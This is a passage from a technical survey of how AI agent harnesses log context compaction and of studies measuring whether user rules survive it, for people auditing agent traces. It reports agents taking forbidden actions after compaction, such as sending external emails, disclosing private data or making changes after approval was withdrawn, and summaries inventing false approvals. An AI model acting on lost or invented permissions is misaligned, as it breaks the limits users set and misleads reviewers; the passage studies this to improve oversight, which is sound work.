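OpenClaw, an open-source agent formerly known as Clawdbot, shortens its context in two ways, but for a long time it recorded only one of them, summarization. Clawdbot's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)* (2026) describes a compaction entry in the transcript that holds the summary, the token count before compaction and a field called firstKeptEntryId. On later turns, the model receives the summary and the messages after the point this field marks. A reviewer can therefore use the transcript to reconstruct how summarization changed the context.

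Besides compaction, OpenClaw uses what it calls pruning, which trims and clears old tool results before a model call. In May 2026, a table in OpenClaw's *Session pruning* stated that compaction was saved in the transcript but pruning was not. The transcript therefore contained every tool result in full, even those the model received only in part.

This can hide a large loss. Under OpenClaw's current limits, a tool result of 10,000 characters can shrink to its first and last 1,500. If the name of a failing test was in the 7,000 characters removed, a reviewer would still find it in the transcript, although the model no longer had it. The reviewer also couldn't tell from the transcript's text alone when the result was pruned, because by default OpenClaw pruned only after the provider's prompt cache had expired, which took five minutes.

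OpenClaw has since changed this. According to the October 2026 version of the page, it now records each shortened result in a marker in the transcript, so that it can send the provider the same shortened text after a restart, and leaves the original entry unchanged. A reviewer can also use the markers to work out what shortened text a call included. OpenClaw saves a full checkpoint of the shortened results from time to time and only the changes in between, so the reviewer has to start from the latest checkpoint before the call and apply the changes that follow it. An excerpt from another copy of the page describes the marker as hidden, so someone scrolling through the conversation may never see it.

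The change doesn't apply when OpenClaw connects directly to Anthropic with an API key, because it then leaves the clearing to Anthropic's servers. OpenClaw keeps the full history locally and writes a line to its program log when clearing occurs, so a reviewer who has only the transcript would not know that anything was cleared.

OpenClaw has also changed how it stores transcripts. According to its *Session state on disk*, they are now rows in an append-only database, and OpenClaw no longer reads the older JSON files while running. A parser written for Clawdbot in January 2026 won't work on a current session.

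### Codex's encrypted summaries

Codex saves each session in a "rollout" file, with one JSON record per line. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) lists five main types of record, including one that Codex writes when it compacts the history. By default, Codex leaves some internal events out of the file.

The contents of the compaction record depend on the model provider. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, by the developer lin-guanguo, reports that Codex sends the history to OpenAI's servers for compaction when it uses OpenAI's models, and has a model write an ordinary summary when it uses another provider's. In the first case, Codex replaces the old history with the one the server returns.

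An example from December 2025, published by lin-guanguo, shows such a record. The message field is empty. The replacement history lists a user message and an assistant message in plain text, followed by a compaction item of encrypted text. An example response from OpenAI has the same structure, with the user's request for a landing page for a dog-petting café kept word for word and followed by a compaction item that can't be read.

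A reviewer can therefore sometimes show that an instruction survived compaction, but can't show that it was lost. The model had the rule about the billing folder if it appears in one of the plain-text messages; otherwise, the rule may still be in the encrypted item, which the reviewer can't read. To reconstruct the readable part of a later call, the reviewer takes the replacement history from the last compaction record before that call and adds the messages that follow.

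OpenAI has also been adding a separate, more detailed trace to Codex. The code change that introduced it defines a data model and tests it on compaction boundaries, among other things. Later changes in the same series connect the trace to live sessions.

### A complete history with no mark

According to UK AISI, Inspect's agents keep the full history, which is convenient for rereading the whole run. But a reviewer who has only that history would see no sign that the context was compacted between the billing rule and the forbidden edit. A log that also records the input to each model call would show the compaction, as Claude Code's request files do.

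Server-side clearing produces the same kind of record when the developer's program saves only its own copy of the conversation.

AG2, a framework for building agents, instead replaces the history itself. It emits one event when a compaction starts and another when it finishes or fails. The completion event gives the number of history entries before and after. A reviewer would know that compaction had reduced, say, 200 entries to 100, but would need an earlier copy to find out what the other 100 contained. At least the reviewer wouldn't think the model still had those entries, since they no longer appear in the history.

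### What OpenTelemetry captures

Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines what a span for a model call can contain. In April 2026, the conventions were still in development. They recommend recording the number of input tokens, but make the text optional:

| Information about the model call | Status in the conventions |
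|---|---|
| Number of input tokens, including cached ones | Recommended |
| The messages the model received | Opt-in |
| The system prompt, if sent separately | Opt-in |
| The tool definitions | Opt-in |

If a developer opts in to recording messages, each span lists them in the order the program sent them. The reviewer can then compare successive calls, as with a full request log. However, the recording software may let users filter or truncate the messages to save space or protect private data. A rule that is missing from the span may still have been in the model's input, so the reviewer needs to know whether the software filtered or truncated the messages.

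The conventions define no attribute for model calls that marks a compaction. If a harness makes an extra call to produce a summary, that call gets a span like any other. The recommended span name combines the operation and the model, such as "chat gpt-4", so the summary call looks the same in a list as the agent's ordinary calls.

Claude Code's own traces have similar limits. Tracing is in beta and off by default. When it is on, each user prompt becomes a span with the resulting model requests and tool runs beneath it. The spans leave out the text of prompts and tool results unless the developer turns on more settings. They record the size of each request. freeCodeCamp reports that Claude Code's telemetry can also show when a compaction happened and how much it shrank the context.

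A sharp drop in new input tokens doesn't necessarily mean that anything left the context. Claude Code reports new input tokens, tokens read from the cache and tokens written to the cache separately, so a request of 160,000 tokens might have only 2,000 new ones, with the rest in the cache. OpenTelemetry's input count is supposed to include cached tokens, so a reviewer who compares traces from different tools should first check which count each one uses.

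### How viewers handle compaction

Viewers differ in how they handle logs that don't explicitly mark where compaction happened. Nilofer's *Context Compaction Visualizer* describes an open-source program that accepts traces in several formats and shows which messages an agent kept, summarized or dropped. For OpenTelemetry traces, the program treats a span as a compaction if its name contains "compress" or "summarize".

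This rule will miss many compactions. The name OpenTelemetry recommends for a summary call contains neither word, and neither do the names of Claude Code's main spans, such as "claude_code.llm_request". Truncation and clearing may produce no span, since they don't require a model call. The rule can also raise false alarms, for instance when an agent's task involves a tool called "summarize_report". Span names alone therefore can't give a complete picture of what an agent remembered and forgot, which Nilofer says the tool provides with no change to the agent's code. The tool is more reliable with its own custom format, where the harness labels each compaction explicitly.

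The tool also asks a model to judge what a compaction lost. Nilofer reports one such test, on a compaction that removed 77,000 tokens from a security review. The model gave the compaction a risk score of 0.85 out of 1 and named three lost findings about login tokens. This single case suggests that the check can find serious losses once the tool has located a compaction and has the text from before and after it. It does not show how often the tool locates compactions.

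A viewer can also hide a boundary that the log does contain. Claude's post advises developers to skip the summary records when they reconstruct a conversation, because no person wrote them. That makes sense for the daily work journal the post describes. In a review of the agent's conduct, however, skipping the summary removes the model's only account of the earlier turns, while the reconstruction still shows the original turns as if the model had them. The summary record in the post also has a field called isVisibleInTranscriptOnly, which could lead a developer to assume that the model never received the summary, although SkyWalking's captured requests show that it did.

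OpenClaw uses different rules to build the displayed history and the model's context. According to OpenClaw, the displayed history starts from the last time the user reset the conversation, and messages after that point stay visible through later compactions. The model's context starts from the most recent reset or compaction. After a compaction, a user can therefore scroll up and read messages that are no longer in the model's context.

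The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, can report how full the context is. But according to a proposal to change the protocol, it can't currently report a compaction or preserve the boundary in the session history. Some agents get around this by describing the compaction in an ordinary message, which an editor can't distinguish from the rest of the agent's reply.

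SkyWalking's tool splits a Claude Code session at each compaction boundary, so a reader can tell whether an entry came before or after a compaction. When the tool has only the session file, it reports its coverage of the model's context as unavailable instead of presenting a reconstruction as the actual input.

### Hard cases for the definition

Some displays make it harder to judge whether a trace misleads about what was in the context.

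#### A placeholder that the viewer expands

OpenClaw replaces older images in the model's input with a short note that it has removed the image data. The transcript still contains the originals, and history viewers can display them. A reviewer may therefore see an error screenshot from many turns ago that the model did not receive on the current call.

The same record of this call can mislead readers or not, depending on how the viewer displays it. If the viewer shows the picture without comment, readers would assume that the model had it too. Showing the note, with an option to open the original picture, avoids this.

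The model may still have some of the information from an image that is no longer in its context. If the agent wrote "the screenshot shows error 42" when it first received the image, and that reply is still in the context, the model has the error number but not the screenshot's other details. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the context still contained the particular fact that mattered to the agent's action.

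Claude Code also shortens some long tool outputs, separately from compaction. Its files keep the shortened version in the message and the full text in a separate field. SkyWalking found the full text to be about 28 KB longer in such cases. A reviewer whose viewer displays the separate field may see output that the model never received.

#### A saved history that the agent never opened

Suppose the harness has saved the old context to a file, as in the OpenCode version that Salle and colleagues tested, and the billing rule is in that file but not in the summary. At call 75, the context contains the file's location but not the rule. The agent could look the rule up, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the model already had it in context.

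To count the rule as present, the reviewer needs to find three things in the trace:

- After the compaction and before call 75, the agent opened or searched the file.
- The result included the rule. A search for "failing tests" could return other passages.
- The harness had not cleared that result, or compacted it away, by call 75.

If the agent never opened the file, a reviewer might still criticize it for failing to check. That is different from criticizing it for disregarding a rule it had read, and the criticism is weaker if nothing in the summary suggested that a rule was missing.

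#### Text that the model had and the viewer hides

The definition doesn't cover the opposite error, in which a viewer omits something the model did receive, such as the queued messages in Claude Code's files. OpenClaw has an entry type for messages that an extension adds to the model's context, and a setting that hides these messages from its terminal display.

Suppose the user in the billing example sent a queued message before call 75 saying "you can edit billing after all". A viewer that shows only ordinary messages would display the original rule and the edit, but not the permission. The missing permission isn't a gap under the definition, because the reviewer hasn't assumed that the model had something it lacked, but the reviewer would still blame the agent for an edit the user had allowed. Anyone reviewing a violation therefore needs to search the context for later permissions as well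 as the original rule.

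## How often instructions survive compaction

When a reviewer can't reconstruct the input to a particular call, it helps to know how often instructions generally survive compaction. Published figures range from 0 to 98 percent. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers tested, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which model wrote the summaries, how long they were and what counted as survival.

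### Rules inserted into long histories

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test suite called ConPACT, prompted by reports of an agent that had deleted a user's emails. They sort side constraints into five types:

| Type | What the constraint limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Never include the user's name |
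| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the response | Reply only in bullet points |

The researchers wrote three constraints of each type and inserted each of the 15 into 50 long histories, giving 750 cases per condition. The histories came from three collections. WildChat contains chats with ChatGPT, and the researchers joined about 128 of them to make each history. Hermes Agent contains runs of a tool-using agent, and each history combined about seven of them. OpenResearcher contains long research runs that each follow a single user request. Each history had about 100,000 tokens, and the constraint came at the end of the first user message, introduced by "For the rest of this session".

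A compactor, either a simple algorithm or a language model with a particular summarization prompt, then shortened the history. GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader of the result could still recover the constraint as a standing instruction. Paraphrases counted, but text on a vaguely similar theme did not. A human annotator checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

The table gives retention, the percentage of constraints still present after compaction:

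| Compactor | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (a small model that picks which tokens to keep) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
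| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

OpenClaw uses Pi's prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. GPT-5.4-mini has a larger context window, so its histories were 220,000 tokens long, with 300 cases per collection.

Wang and colleagues report a mean retention of 17 percent, the plain average of the 24 figures in this table. The mean depends heavily on which compactors are included. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50 percent and the rest average 6 percent, so the mean doesn't give the odds that an instruction survives in any particular harness.

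The same model with the same prompt can give very different results on different datasets. With Pi's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the constraints in OpenResearcher and 6.7 percent in WildChat. An OpenResearcher history contains only one or two user messages, so a constraint in one of them is a large part of what the user said. A WildChat history of 100,000 tokens has about 257 user messages on a range of subjects, and the constraint is in the first.

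#### Position, repetition and wording

Constraints are much more likely to survive compaction when they appear late in the history. When gpt-oss-120b summarized Hermes Agent histories with Pi's prompt, it kept 36 percent of the constraints in the first user message, 57 percent of those in the middle and 80 percent of those in the last. With histories half as long, the figures were 59, 70 and 81 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that retention depends on how far a constraint is from the instruction to summarize, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the length brings an early constraint much closer to that instruction but hardly moves a late one. Users tend to give rules like the one about the billing folder at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.

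Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive compaction. Repeating it helped, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions and almost none after 30. When the constraint didn't mention the rest of the session, labeling it as important raised retention on Hermes Agent from 9 to 22 percent for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt.

Changing the summarizer's instructions helped more. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that asked for every constraint that should govern later responses raised retention on WildChat from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models still lost most of the constraints.

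### From retention to behavior

ConPACT also tests behavior, because a model can ignore a constraint that survived compaction or happen to comply with one that was lost. After compaction, a model receives a request and chooses between two responses. For example, if the constraint is never to send emails, the user asks the model to email someone, and the model can either draft the message or send it.

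The researchers compare three compliance rates to calculate effective retention, or ER:

ER = (compacted − no rule) / (rule restated − no rule)

"No rule" is the compliance rate with the full history and no constraint. "Compacted" is the rate when the constraint was in the history before compaction. "Rule restated" is the rate when the constraint comes between the compacted context and the request. An ER of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means the constraint had no effect.

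For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt on Hermes Agent, stating the constraint before compaction raised the rate from 46.1 to 58.5 percent, while restating it afterward raised the rate from 46.1 to 98.3 percent. The first gain was 12.4 points, about 24 percent of the second gain of 52.2 points.

Both of the formula's reference points can distort the score. The baseline uses the full history, and a shorter context can change the answers by itself. LLMLingua-2 scored 0.075 for this reason even though it kept no constraints in these histories, so small positive scores are weak evidence that constraints survived. The upper reference point places the constraint right before the request, where a model is most likely to follow it. When gpt-oss-120b had the full history with the constraint at the start, it complied 65.1 percent of the time. That rate gives a score of only 0.36, so most of the shortfall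 would have existed without compaction.

Two other models complied more often after compaction than before it. With the constraint at the start of the full history, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent without any constraint. After compaction, it complied 59.8 percent of the time. Gemma-4-E4B's compliance rose from 39.3 to 45.8 percent. The shorter context may explain some of the increase, but the results also fit the earlier distinction between a rule that is absent and one that is present but unused. With the rule in 100,000 tokens of context, both models complied almost as rarely as they did without it.

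Wang and colleagues also tested six of the constraints while letting gpt-oss-120b respond freely and call tools. Compliance was 31.8 percent after compaction and 99.7 percent when they restated the constraint. The two-option format therefore didn't cause the low compliance after compaction.

#### Constraints people had actually written

Inserted constraints are often unrelated to the surrounding work, so a summarizer might reasonably treat them as minor. To check this, the researchers collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, along with agents' coding runs on those issues. None of the six compactors tested kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, the best summarizer in the main test, was not one of the six.

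Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent of these constraints but almost none of the inserted ones, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked. Compliance was between 80 and 86 percent for every compactor, even LLMLingua-2, which kept under 1 percent of the constraints, so losing them did not usually lead to a violation. But there is no proper baseline, because the agents had the constraints while producing the histories, and their later work may reflect them.

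### Rules followed by a forbidden request

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) designed a test in which a lost rule would matter immediately. (This is not the Chen who led the work on *Slipstream*.) Each episode begins with a rule, continues with harmless work and ends with a request that the agent would normally fulfill by breaking the rule. Five of the nine tasks involve company policies, such as a ban on emails outside the company or on purchases above $100. The other four involve safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. A program checks the agent's final tool call, so counting violations doesn't require a model's judgment.

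The main experiment tested seven models on nine tasks under seven conditions, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Without any rule, the agents took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time. When the rule was in an uncompacted context, they never did. After compaction, they took it 30 percent of the time. That rate ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, and was 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

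Compliance was perfect before compaction in Chen's tests, but in ConPACT, gpt-oss-120b often ignored a constraint at the start of a long history. Chen's histories were much shorter. One test of whether length alone caused violations used an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. Chen's design therefore separates the loss of a rule from context rot more cleanly than ConPACT does, but it doesn't test the added difficulty of a very long context.

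#### What happened when the rule survived

For five of the models, Chen had a language model judge whether the compacted context still contained the rule. The rule was still there in 90 of 405 cases, and none of those agents broke it. In the other 315 cases, 38 percent of the agents broke it. These cases include runs with hostile content in the agent's input, which can make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

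The exact number of surviving rules is uncertain because different judges agreed on only 62 to 83 percent of cases. But a majority vote of three judges on 81 episodes gave nearly the same violation rates, 0 and 40 percent. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the percentage of violations for each pairing, with 15 episodes in each:

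| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The violation rate ranged from 9 to 60 percent depending on the summarizer, averaged across agents, and from 29 to 55 percent depending on the agent, averaged across summarizers, so the summarizer mattered more. GLM seemed safe in the main experiment largely because its summaries kept the rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 8 of 15 episodes. A harness that uses a cheaper model to write summaries can therefore make a reliable agent less reliable.

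#### Where the rule was, and how short the summary was

Chen then gave three models the same policies in different ways. When the policy was in a system message that the harness preserved, compaction caused no additional violations. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. A reviewer should therefore check where a rule was placed before asking how well the summarizer works.

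In the main experiment, compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 points but violations of safety norms by only 6. Even without instructions, models often refuse to delete a production database or disclose private data, but only a rule in the context would keep them from sending external emails.

The headline rate of 30 percent comes from a severe test, because Chen deliberately set a tight limit on summary length. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. A harness that allows 2,000 tokens for a summary has more room for rules, but it may be summarizing 20 or 30 times as much history, so Chen's results for longer summaries don't transfer directly either.

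The problem also occurred with an existing summarizer from LangMem, a memory library from LangChain. With it, DeepSeek-V4 violated the rule in 95 percent of 20 episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent. GLM-5.1's good result in the main experiment did not carry over to this summarizer.

### Rules in long tasks and real sessions

Salle and colleagues measured how well rules survived many compactions in a single run. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first user message, which OpenCode's summary replaces, gives three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

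On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The averages conceal a large difference between models:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

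These figures correspond to retention of 83, 41 and 9 percent on the same tasks with the same harness and prompt. The GPT models usually compacted more often than Claude, so they probably account for a growing share of the later summaries. They also omitted more rules from the start, so part of the rise in the average could come from this change in the mix of models. The rest could come from losses carried over from one summary to the next.

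Claude Sonnet 5 judged the summaries in this test, counting a rule as missing unless the summary explicitly stated it. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two sets of labels mostly matched. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had counted a rule as kept and the researcher had not, so the test may slightly undercount the rules lost.

#### Instructions from people using coding agents

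The same paper gives a more reassuring figure for ordinary use. Salle and colleagues studied 44 compacted sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before the compaction, and the next summary preserved 81 percent of them.

Summaries omitted 6.2 percent of feature requirements, such as a request for a particular button. They omitted 35.9 percent of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, such as a ban on changing certain files. The rule about the billing folder is a scope exclusion, the type they omitted most often.

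Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer writes down what the agent needs to continue, and that an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. An agent can also recover many feature requirements from the code it has already written, but an untouched folder contains no sign that the user wanted it left alone.

Few of the omissions had a measurable effect. Of the 48 omitted constraints that were followed up, half never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the other 24, or 29 percent, compared with 19 percent of the preserved constraints that became relevant. On ProgramBench, excluding runs in which the agent broke a rule before the first compaction, agents broke 0.6 percent of omitted rules and 0.3 percent of preserved ones before the next compaction. Both differences could be due to chance. Chen found a much larger effect because every episode ended with a request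 that tested the rule.

### Why the rates differ

The retention figures come from quite different situations:

| Test | Rules | Models that wrote the summaries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConPACT, inserted rules | 15 constraints, each at the start of long histories | Three open-weight models and GPT-5.4-mini | 0 to 98% |
| ConPACT, GitHub issues | 126 constraints from issue authors | Three open-weight models | 21 to 29% |
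| *Governance Decay* | One policy or safety norm per episode | Five models, with tight word limits | 22% |
| ProgramBench | Three rules in the first message | Two GPT models and Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 to 83% |
| SWE-chat | 269 constraints from developers | The models in users' Claude Code sessions | 81% |

The choice of summarizer explains much of the variation. This is clearest in ProgramBench, where all three models had the same tasks, harness and prompt. A newer or larger model isn't necessarily safer. A reviewer also needs to know the prompt, because in ConPACT, GPT-5.4-mini did worse with Pi's prompt than with Anthropic's on WildChat but much better on the other two collections.

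Summary length matters too. ConPACT's language models reduced 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860, whereas Anthropic's example summary had 2,000 to 3,000. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress the instruction files of 20 coding projects to different lengths with Claude Code's compaction command. It kept 53 percent of the safety rules at half the original length, 39 percent at a quarter and 24 percent at a tenth, although it was prompted to keep every safety rule word for word. Some of the losses may have occurred because the researchers cut any output that exceeded the limit down to length before scoring it.

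Zerhoudi and colleagues also compressed the files five times, by half each time, after which 10 percent of the rules remained. If each rule had an independent 53 percent chance of surviving each round, 4 percent would have remained. Rules that survived one round seem to have been more likely to survive the next, perhaps because they were more clearly worded or more prominent.

Real instructions do not necessarily survive compaction better than artificial ones. ConPACT included real constraints from GitHub issues, and its compactors lost most of them. SWE-chat's 81 percent retention probably has more to do with other differences, including what the researchers counted as a constraint. More than a third of its 269 constraints were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always keep. Retention was about 64 percent for process instructions and scope exclusions, which are closer to this literature's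 definition of side constraints.

The definition of "retained" also differs. ConPACT's judge required the constraint to be stated as an instruction, and ProgramBench's judge required each rule to be stated explicitly. For SWE-chat, the summary only had to clearly imply the constraint. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied the same instructions a little more strictly and put retention at 75.5 percent instead of 81. The wording of the test can move the result by several points, but it's unlikely to explain a difference between 20 and 80 percent.

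Some tests are designed so that compaction can't remove the original instructions. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes a harness that carries the system prompt and the task instruction forward unchanged and summarizes only the work that follows. An agent's success rate in such a test is therefore no evidence of how well the summarizer preserves instructions.

### Keeping rules away from the summarizer

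Since even explicit requests to preserve rules often fail, a safer approach is to keep the rules out of the summarizer's reach.

#### Pinning

In pinning, the harness stores a rule separately and adds it unchanged to the context after each compaction. Chen tested this on all seven models, and violations fell from 30 percent to 0. The rule took up about 47 tokens, compared with the 10,000 left after compaction in the billing example. Pinning still worked when the harness also pinned 15 unrelated rules. Pinning didn't make agents overly cautious. In a separate test with permitted requests, they completed 99 percent with the rule pinned and 90 percent with it in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

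Chen's method requires a rule that the harness can extract as a quotation, so it doesn't cover expectations that a user never spelled out. A user may also legitimately withdraw a rule, so the model has to decide whether later text comes from someone entitled to change it. Chen concludes that a model can't reliably tell this from the text alone and that the harness needs a separate, trusted channel for such changes.

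Instructions can also be lost because there isn't enough space for them. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that pins every line it classifies as a safety rule or a procedure and compresses the rest. It kept all the rules it had identified when the text was cut to half its original length, but only 80 percent when it was cut to a tenth. In a few projects, rules and procedures made up so much of the text that they barely fit even at half length. The system's final check rejected the result in 28 percent of those cases. Without that check, the system would have silently dropped more than half of the rules it was supposed to keep.

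A pinned rule may also conflict with the summary next to it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, inserted a false approval into the summary, then added a statement of the true permissions to the context. The statement only partly overrode the false approval. Pinning therefore works best if the harness also checks that the summary doesn't contradict the pinned text.

#### A separate extractor

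Wang and colleagues automated the search for constraints. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives. It also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list of constraints found so far. When it finds a new constraint, it writes a one-sentence version, and the harness adds this to the list. After each compaction, the harness appends the whole list to the summary.

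The extractor retained 93.7 percent of constraints on Hermes Agent, 95.1 percent on OpenResearcher and 90.3 percent on WildChat. Compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Because the extractor reads only user messages, it added at most about 13 seconds of processing per 100,000 tokens of history.

The inserted constraints behind these results all began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognize as lasting instructions. The extractor is prompted to ignore instructions that concern only the current task and to leave out uncertain cases. It might therefore skip "do not touch the billing folder" in a message about a particular refactoring job, even though the user expects the rule to hold for hundreds of calls.

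The extractor was least likely to list the most consequential rules, such as a ban on sending emails. It retained 97 percent of preferences but only 88 percent of limits on actions, and 83 percent of those limits in WildChat. The score also doesn't count instructions that the extractor records by mistake, which could restrict an agent in ways the user never intended.

Because the extractor reads only user messages, it would miss a billing rule that the agent read in a file of project guidelines. The procedure, as described in the paper, adds constraints and skips duplicates but has no step for removing a constraint that the user has withdrawn.

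Rules phrased as facts are also hard to recognize. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4-mini identified all of them as rules when they were written as commands, but only 62 percent when they were written as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A developer's statement that "the billing folder belongs to another team" is hard to recognize as a rule for the same reason. Asking the model whether removing a statement would make some action unsafe raised its recognition of plain statements to 90 percent, but it then missed a few more rules in the other forms.

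### What a trace must show about pinned text

Pinning changes the context without changing the conversation, so a trace of the conversation alone becomes misleading in a new way. Suppose the harness had pinned the billing rule, but the session file contained only the boundary and the summary. A reviewer following the reconstruction steps would find no rule after the boundary and conclude that the agent had lost it. The reviewer would then wrongly excuse the violation, even though the agent had the rule at call 75.

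For each compaction, the trace therefore has to include the exact pinned text that went into the new context and its position there. A setting showing that pinning was on isn't enough, because the extractor may have missed the rule or the text may not have fit. If the list of rules has changed since the last compaction, the reviewer also needs to see what the harness added or removed, and on whose authority.

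The trace should link each pinned rule to the message it came from and show whether the harness copied the user's words or a model rephrased them. ConPACT's extractor saves a short quotation from the user alongside its own version, so a reviewer can compare the two. If the user wrote "do not touch the billing folder" and the pinned list has "avoid unnecessary changes to billing", the agent had a weaker rule than the one the user gave.

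Pinned text also has to be distinguishable from the summary, because summarizers sometimes invent rules. Chu examined over 2,000 summaries by two small open-weight models, for tasks with a fixed record of what the agent was allowed to do. Two AI readers confirmed that 1.2 percent of one model's summaries and 2.4 percent of the other's contained restrictions that the record didn't support. They confirmed false approvals in 0.1 and 1.3 percent, respectively. These are minimum figures, since the readers checked only the summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

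In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but according to the summary he had approved it on one condition. The agent that continued from this summary made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent made the change in none of the runs. A viewer that displays the summary and the pinned rules as one block would present that invented approval as having the same authority as the user's words.

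## What happens to evidence and reasons after compaction

Compaction can remove evidence as well as instructions. Evidence here means tool results, file contents, error messages and the agent's own reasons for its decisions. An agent may rely on any of these much later, for instance when it reports to the user at the end of a task.

### Four states of a piece of evidence

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests at call 20, before changing any code. The log shows two failures in the invoice module, both due to a missing time zone setting. The agent then works on the module for 70 calls. At call 90 it writes in its report that the two invoice failures predate its changes. By then, the log could be in any of four states:

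| State at call 90 | What the agent has | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the context | The full log | The log itself |
| Reported in a summary | A line such as "two invoice tests failed before the refactor" | The summarizer's account of the log |
| Absent but recoverable | Nothing about the failures, though a copy of the log is on disk | None, unless the agent opens the copy first |
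| Absent for good | Nothing about the failures, and no copy it can reach | None, so the agent is guessing or inferring |

In all four cases, the trace shows the log at call 20 and a matching sentence at call 90, so a reader would naturally assume that the agent took the sentence from the log. Checking the sentence against the log doesn't distinguish the cases, because the sentence is true in all of them. To tell them apart, the reader needs the context the agent had at call 90.

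A test log that compaction removes can be lost to the agent even if the stored history still contains it. Whether the loss is permanent depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can restore the old version of the code can rerun the tests and get much the same log, but it can't reproduce an error that a remote server returned once.

A summary can keep some facts from a log and omit others. For example, if a log shows that a time zone setting caused several failures, but the summary gives only the number of failures, the agent has no basis for blaming the setting.

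Reasons are particularly likely to be lost permanently, because the agent can't reread them as it can a file. Semenov and Dorofeev point out that a full history preserves the chain from a tool's output to the decision it informed and the action that followed. A prose summary turns this chain into a narrative and loses the links between the steps.

### Whether the loss shows in task scores

If agents often needed evidence that compaction had removed, compacting more often should lower their scores. Salle and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench; PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch; and PostTrainBench, in which it gives a small language model further training. They kept the harness the same and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

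The compaction threshold made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores were similar at all thresholds. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion about any model.

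Salle and colleagues used only three papers from PaperBench and two programs from ProgramBench, with two runs per task and setting. Each PaperBench average therefore comes from about six runs, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

They also compared ways of compacting, all at 160,000 tokens. On PaperBench, the results were:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
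| Ordinary summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Summary, with old tool results cleared | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Summary, with old reasoning removed first | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Summary, with the old context saved to a file | Near baseline | Near baseline | About 0.24 |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear drop | 0.43 | 0.18 |

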